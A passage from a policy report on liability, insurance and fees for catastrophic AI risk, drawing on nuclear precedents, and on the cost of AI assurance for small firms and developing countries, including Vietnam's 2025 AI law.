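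| Public backstop | Nuclear power until 1982, fuel tanks, terrorism | Companies take less care unless the fee reflects their risk |

Liability caps and free backstops weaken safety incentives the most. Suppose an AI developer could spend $20 million a year to cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The safeguard would prevent an average of $50 million in losses a year, so it is worth buying. But if the law caps the developer's liability at $10 billion, the developer saves an average of only $5 million a year and has no financial reason to buy it.

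A free government promise to pay the other $90 billion would help the victims, but the developer would still save only $5 million by adding the safeguard. The government could restore the incentive by charging a fee that falls by $45 million when the developer adds the safeguard. To set that fee, it would have to know how much the safeguard reduces the risk.

The US government charged reactor operators for its promise to pay, but the fee was a fixed amount per unit of each plant's maximum power output. Trout (2024) points out in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that an operator could lower the fee by building a smaller plant but not by running it more safely.

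Regulators and the industry gave utilities other reasons to be careful. Utilities that want property insurance from the nuclear industry's mutual must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive lost the job. Reactor owners have good reason to support such inspections, because each may have to help pay for the others' accidents.

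### A nuclear-style law for AI developers

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar system for frontier developers. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer would be liable even if it had taken reasonable care, and victims could not sue anyone else, such as a business that used the model. The law would cap the developer's liability and require it to buy insurance. Because only the developer would be liable, insurers could offer it more coverage instead of reserving some for claims against other companies.

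Trout answers the objection about caps by noting that bankruptcy already limits what a developer can lose. A developer worth $30 billion cannot lose more than $30 billion, even if it causes $200 billion of damage. If the law capped liability at $100 billion and made the developer insure the full amount, the developer and its insurer together would have more than three times as much at stake. Trout doubts that a cap much higher than $200 billion would lead to more care.

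This works only if somebody sells the insurance, and AI policies currently have limits in the tens of millions of dollars. The argument also doesn't apply to a developer worth more than the cap, because it could pay for more of the damage and the cap would just protect its shareholders.

Trout's 2025 article suggests a more modest requirement of about $2 billion or more. It would apply only to a few leading developers and cover only specific catastrophes that insurers usually exclude, such as failures of critical infrastructure. After talking with insurers, Trout thinks a few might sell several hundred million dollars of cover at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the limit. Cover much above $500 million would probably be unavailable. At that price, $500 million of AI cover would cost $30 million to $50 million a year, while the owner of a single-reactor nuclear site pays about $1.1 million for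 the same limit.

Trout therefore expects the law to create its own insurer, either a mutual or a compulsory joint company like the nuclear insurers' pool. The law would also bar captives, because if the largest developers insured themselves, smaller ones would have no cover.

CSIS and Trout et al. both suggest three layers of cover like those for nuclear power. Private insurers might cover the first $500 million, the AI industry would share the next tens of billions, and the government would pay above that. The second layer is much harder to arrange for AI because so few companies would share it. To match the nuclear industry's $15 billion, each of six developers would have to promise $2.5 billion, compared with $158 million per reactor. If an accident bankrupted the developer that caused it, the other five would owe $3 billion each. Catastrophe bonds could bring in outside investors, but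 they provide only about 0.5% of the cover in the cyber market.

The law would also have to specify when the government pays. CSIS wants Congress to define in advance what kind of model failure counts, how large the losses must be and which official decides. It cites the drug company Merck, whose insurers argued that a 2017 cyberattack was an act of war, so their policies did not cover it. The dispute over roughly $1.4 billion lasted until 2024. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) similarly expects disagreements about what counts as an AI incident. CSIS would have Congress prepare the backstop now but collect data on AI losses before authorising it, so that the amounts are not set without evidence.

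### Charging for disasters that nobody could pay for

Insurance cannot compensate people for a disaster that destroys the insurer or humanity. A fee or a fine could still make a developer more careful beforehand. AI policy writers disagree about who should set it.

Trout's second 2024 paper proposes that the government charge developers a fee each time they train a very large model. The fee would depend on how dangerous experts think the model is. A regular survey would ask them how likely a model of a certain size is to cause a particular disaster, and how they expect others to answer. A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would reward answers that are more common than respondents predicted. For example, if 30% of respondents put the risk above 1% but respondents had predicted that 15% would, that answer would earn a positive score based on the logarithm of 30 ÷ 15.

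In theory, this makes honesty the best strategy for anyone who expects most others to be honest. Developers would still want a low fee, so Trout suggests ignoring a company's own answers when setting its fee and making sure independent experts greatly outnumber developers. But honest experts can still be wrong, and without past disasters to check their answers against, the survey might produce a precise fee based on a mistake they share.

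The government would spend the fees on safety research, favouring projects that several developers support. It would top up their contributions under this formula:

total funding = (√first contribution + √second contribution + …)²

A project would receive $16 million if four developers gave it $1 million each, but only $4 million if one developer gave it the whole $4 million.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would rely more on courts. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have become a catastrophe, Weil wants courts to add punitive damages for the risk the developer took. Suppose each release of a certain kind of model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, or $100 million per release on average. If one release in ten instead leads to a smaller accident and a lawsuit, the court could add $1 billion to the damages each time.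 The added damages would then also average $100 million per release.

Trout objects that Weil's approach would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might violate the US Constitution's guarantee of due process. Courts would also have to guess the size of a risk that experts struggle to estimate, so awards could vary widely and companies might find it safer to invest in lawyers than in safeguards. Developers would at least pay Trout's fee before an accident and see which risks increase it. But Weil's approach needs no new agency and bases each penalty on something that went wrong.

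Weil also co-wrote the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, which recommends liability without proof of fault for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI. It reserves the wider punitive damages for uninsurable catastrophes.

### How well the comparisons fit

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls civil nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI, because in both industries an accident could cost more than the usual ways of compensating victims can cover. CSIS thinks there is an important difference, because the United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, while a faulty AI model may be running inside thousands of companies at once. The nuclear rules therefore fit the few AI developers much better than the many businesses that use their models. Those businesses are more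 like petrol stations, which are numerous and often small, except that one faulty model can affect all the businesses using it on the same day.

The first nuclear insurers also had few past losses to learn from, so the lack of them for AI is a weaker objection than it seems. Trout also points out that a live AI system is much cheaper to test than a working reactor. But tests reveal only the failures that testers know to look for, and the most expensive accident may be one that nobody thought of. Insurers learned from terrorism how costly an unforeseen loss can be.

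A bigger problem is that engineers have not agreed on how to make a frontier model safe. An insurer can charge less for a new fuel tank with a leak detector because it knows such tanks leak less. It has no list of comparable safeguards for a model that might help someone build a weapon. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments give insurers summary scores from classified tests of such abilities, scores that no private tester could produce.

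AI also changes much faster than the technologies in the older cases. Nuclear inspectors can return to the same reactor for decades and learn its weaknesses. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months, or eightfold during a one-year policy. The insurer could limit the policy to a named version of the model and test each new version before covering it. A developer that releases a model every few months would then need its insurer's approval several times a year, and an insurer that every developer had to use could delay the whole industry if it had too few testers.

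## Small developers and developing economies

When auditors, incident responders and insurers are scarce, the richest buyers usually get their services first. A small company may have to leave a market while a larger competitor stays, and a poorer country may pass a law that no local provider can help companies follow.

### What an assessment costs a small company

BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) lists prices for the outside assessments under the EU's AI Act that BSI hopes to offer once it is designated to do so. The daily rate is €2,390 for assessing how a company manages quality and €4,356 for examining a system's documents, data and models. A company with up to ten sites would also pay a non-refundable application fee of €6,535 and at least €2,720 a year to maintain its certificate.

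Five days of each kind of assessment would cost about €43,000 in the first year. BSI gives the smallest companies a 20% discount, which cuts the bill to about €34,000. That is 3.4% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of €1 million, while the full price is about 0.004% for one with revenue of €1 billion. A large company would probably need more days, but not enough to make its share of revenue as high.

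Developers with more money can also manage the wait better. BSI charges €10,925 a day, two and a half times its standard rate, for "dedicated" reviews, which are easier to plan around. A large company can live off its other products while it waits, but for a start-up the wait may cost more than the assessment. If the wait lasted 13 to 18 months, as it often does for medical devices, a start-up that spends €100,000 a month would need €1.3 million to €1.8 million to survive without sales.

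Preparation adds to the cost. In 2021 Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated the AI Act's costs and included hundreds of thousands of euros for setting up a quality management system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), the European Commission left this out of its own estimate because it believed most companies making AI already had such a system. That assumption is more plausible for an established maker of medical devices than for a start-up with six employees.

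Small companies are also less likely to have insurance that might pay for an AI failure. Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* estimates that 60–70% of large companies have cyber insurance, compared with 10–20% of small and medium-sized ones and 5–10% of the very smallest. Swiss Re sells reinsurance to cyber insurers and would benefit if this market grew, but the gap is too wide to dismiss.

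### Exempting small companies

Some laws avoid the problem by exempting small companies from audits, as an Illinois law and the Digital Services Act do. The AI Act offers small companies help instead. Holistic AI's *What Considerations Have Been Made for SMEs Under the EU AI Act?* describes free, priority access to sandboxes, where companies can test a product under a regulator's supervision, and regular reviews of their compliance costs.

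An exemption from audits can save a small developer a lot of money. Even an AAL-1 audit, which costs $300,000 to $600,000, would take 6% to 12% of the revenue of a developer that earns $5 million a year. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a company with no sales may have raised enough money to train a frontier model, and a tiny company can download a powerful model and remove its safeguards.

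Lawmakers could require audits of small developers and pay most of the bill. Covering 80% of an annual $400,000 audit for each of ten small developers would cost $3.2 million a year. The subsidy would remove their cost disadvantage but would not shorten the wait for an auditor, so the regulator would also have to reserve some auditors' time for small developers.

### What practitioners in developing countries report

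*Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a February 2026 Partnership on AI brief by Dias, draws on interviews with 20 people who assess AI in East and Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa. They worked for civil society groups, assurance firms and universities.

Many of them named a lack of computing power as a major obstacle. About 75% of the world's clusters of AI chips are in the United States, and only 33 countries have data centres that can train or run AI models. Renting chips through Google's cloud service costs about $500 to $64,000 a month. When Stanford University ran HELM, a broad set of tests, on 30 models, it spent $38,001 on access to the closed ones and used about 19,500 hours of chip time on the open ones. Testing a single model costs much less, but an auditor has to repeat the tests when the model changes.

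Assessors also often need several months, or longer if they have to adapt foreign tests. Skilled people are scarce because training is expensive and many of those who get it emigrate for better pay. Certification bodies often lack the money and staff to take on AI. Data protection laws can also make testing more expensive. AICE Africa, a research organisation in Kenya, had to use costly techniques because laws in the region restrict moving personal data across borders.

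Demand is also weak, because most developing countries do not require AI assurance by law and few have many local developers who might buy it voluntarily. One interviewee said the companies paying for it mostly have international clients and want to satisfy foreign rules such as the AI Act. European mandates may therefore already support some auditors in poorer countries, although those auditors work on systems that European customers will use.

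Twenty interviews are too few to show how common each problem is, and the interviewees, who assess AI for a living, would benefit from more spending on assessment. The figures on chips and public budgets are firmer evidence, and they show a similar gap.

### Rebuilding a bias test for India

Even a well-funded foreign audit can miss harms that matter locally. BBQ, a widely used bias test, might ask a model which of two job applicants from different social groups lied, without giving it enough information to tell. A model that keeps blaming the same group is biased. The test covers traits such as race, gender and religion but leaves out caste, a common basis for discrimination in India, so a hiring model could pass it and still favour upper-caste applicants there.

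Dias describes how Indian evaluators rebuilt the test. They removed, changed and added questions by hand, then had people check that each one made sense in India. They machine-translated the questions into seven Indian languages and had human translators check the results. They also had to develop new ways of scoring the answers before they could run any experiments. India has 22 official languages, so the new version still covers only some of them.

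In 2025, government agencies from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the UK and elsewhere jointly tested models' safeguards in ten languages. They found that safeguards were weaker in languages other than English, and that machine translation of the test datasets was not good enough. A developer could therefore truthfully report that its model refuses dangerous requests, even though the model is less safe for people who write in Swahili or Telugu.

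### Responders and insurers by region

National computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs) are more widespread than AI auditors. The *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), found that 139 countries had a national CSIRT and 55 had neither a team nor plans under way for one. ITU's *National CIRT* puts the current number at 143. In an older ITU count, Africa had only 19 of the world's 131 teams. The index does not measure the quality of the teams. Even a good team may be unable to stop a model that a company runs from another continent.

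Insurance is more concentrated. Swiss Re Institute's *World insurance in 2026* (2026) shows that the United States accounted for 44% of the world's insurance premiums in 2025, compared with 1.8% for India and 1.0% for Brazil. No African country was among the 20 largest markets. Allianz (2026) puts India's spending on insurance at about €85 per person. International Finance magazine reports Allianz's regional figures for property and casualty insurance, which includes most liability cover.

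| Measure | Well-supplied place | Poorly supplied place |
|---|---|---|
| Recent public funding for AI safety | United States, $82 million | India, about $2 million |
| Countries with a national CSIRT | High-income, 89% | Low-income, 46% |
| Property and casualty premiums as a share of GDP | North America, 4.3% | Asia, 1.3% |
| Cyber insurance premiums in 2026 | North America, $10.7 billion | Latin America, $0.28 billion |

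Asia's 1.3% includes rich countries such as Japan, so the figure for its poorer countries may be lower. Asia Insurance Review's *Asia a key global growth engine for the cyber insurance market* (2026) cites research showing that in many Asian markets fewer than 5% of small businesses buy separate cyber cover. If a developing country made insurance compulsory for AI companies, many of them would have to buy it from foreign insurers, which are now adding AI exclusions.

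### Five ways to fill the gap

| Remedy | What a country gains | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Accept foreign audits | Experienced auditors at little cost | Control over what the auditor checks; tests for local harms |
| Pool with neighbours | Shared costs and more bargaining power | The freedom to set rules alone; attention to smaller languages |
| Use donor money | Equipment and training it could not afford | Some say over priorities; certainty that the money will continue |
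| Check company practice first | Checks that need few chips or AI specialists | Direct evidence of how the model behaves |
| Rely on larger markets' rules | Safer products without its own regulator | Influence over the rules and their timing |

A foreign audit is most useful for checking facts that are the same everywhere, such as how well a developer protects its model from theft, and much less useful for checking how the model treats people in local languages. Digital Watch's *Ensuring Safe AI* (2026) covers a debate in Delhi at which Vukosi Marivate, who works on African-language technology, criticised Singapore's idea that a company could test a system once and comply everywhere. Marivate worried that this would overlook local languages and leave policymakers without the capacity to monitor AI themselves.

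A country could accept a foreign audit and require a short local test. Suppose a full audit costs $400,000 and a local test $40,000. If ten countries each demanded a full audit, the developer would pay $4 million. One shared audit and ten local tests would cost $800,000, and local evaluators would get some of the work.

Neighbouring countries can share the cost of the local tests. Southeast Asian governments have agreed on a common guide to AI governance with a template for assessing risks, and the research programme AI Singapore has built a set of tests that covers several of the region's languages. But the region has about 1,200 languages, so speakers of most of them would still have to wait for tests in their own. *Transparency for Trust* (Oliveira, Veiga and colleagues, 2025) proposes regional sandboxes and a forum where developing countries can compare methods. It warns that sandboxes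 can come to privilege the companies inside them, and that the results may not carry over into formal regulation.

Pooling works less well for insurance, because a fault in a popular AI model could hit every country in the pool at once.

Donors already pay for some incident response. ITU has assessed the needs of more than 80 countries but set up or improved national incident response teams in only 17, perhaps because writing an assessment is much easier than staffing a team for years. In 2025, it carried out eleven more assessments and had projects under way to set up teams in six countries. The UN also plans a Global Fund for AI, which Dias wants to support assurance. Companies can be donors too. Google invested $1 billion over five years in Africa's digital economy, including training. But if a developer trains a country's auditors, those auditors may later have to judge its products.

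Dias recommends that countries with little money assess company practices early on. An assessor can check whether a hospital records its AI system's mistakes and whether a doctor can overrule it, without renting computing hardware. These checks are therefore a sensible first step in assessing companies that use AI. They are a weaker substitute for testing the model when the danger lies in the model itself.

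Relying on larger markets' rules is the cheapest remedy, but also the easiest to lose. When the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI, it also delayed any benefit to countries that were counting on them. Even once the rules apply, a company can sell a version with fewer safeguards outside Europe, and the rules do not cover products sold only within a developing country. Oliveira and colleagues add that imported rules often fit poorly with lower-income countries' legal systems, languages and digital capacity.

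### How Vietnam's law deals with missing suppliers

Vietnam's AI law, adopted on 10 December 2025, took effect on 1 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws. High-risk systems need a conformity assessment before use, as in the EU, and another after significant changes.

Vietnam limits the demand for assessments by restricting which AI systems need them. The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins reports that the heavier duties apply only to systems on a list the prime minister issued on 30 June 2026, and that they took effect for those systems on 15 August. The government can lengthen the list as more assessors become available, but a dangerous system escapes assessment until it is added.

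The state can also do part of the testing. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* explains that results from a supervised sandbox can count towards the conformity assessment, or officials can use them to reduce or waive some duties. Sandbox testing reduces the need for private assessors but requires officials who can judge the tests. The law also gives start-ups and small companies priority access to public computing power and test environments.

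Other parts of the law apply when the checks fail. According to LuatVietnam's summary, *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (2025), companies must fix serious incidents and report them through a government portal, and officials may suspend or recall a system. Foreign providers of listed systems need a local presence so that officials have somebody to contact. Providers must also pay for damage even if they followed every rule. This protects victims when an assessment was poor, but only if the provider has the money or insurance to pay them.

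Lawmakers may have had other reasons for these choices, and the law is too new to judge by its results. Still, its design lets Vietnam start with few private auditors if government officials can do the work.

### Whether poorer countries should wait

One argument for delay is that a government struggling to prevent hunger has better uses for a small budget than checking chatbots. If only expensive foreign auditors can issue a certificate, the requirement may also drive out local start-ups and leave the market to American and Chinese companies. Strict professional standards could also exclude local auditors, who often lack internationally recognised qualifications. Dias adds a diplomatic risk, since the AI Act has already led to threats of tariffs against the EU, and most developing countries could not withstand that pressure.

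People in developing countries may need protection more, however. AI-enabled hate speech and disinformation have fuelled violence in Myanmar, Ethiopia and elsewhere, according to Dias. India and Brazil have the most ChatGPT users after the United States, so many people there already face whatever risks the models carry. Safeguards are often weaker in their languages, and they are less likely to get an insurance payment or help from a skilled response team if something goes wrong. Delaying mandates may not bring more auditors, because there is so little local demand for audits.

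There is a strong case for delaying costly outside audits of small local companies, but a much weaker one for delaying duties that a large foreign developer can meet with its own staff. A country could immediately require these developers to report incidents, name a local contact and publish which local languages they have tested their safeguards in. A developer that has done the tests can publish the list at almost no cost. If it hasn't, the government knows which languages to test first with its own small budget.
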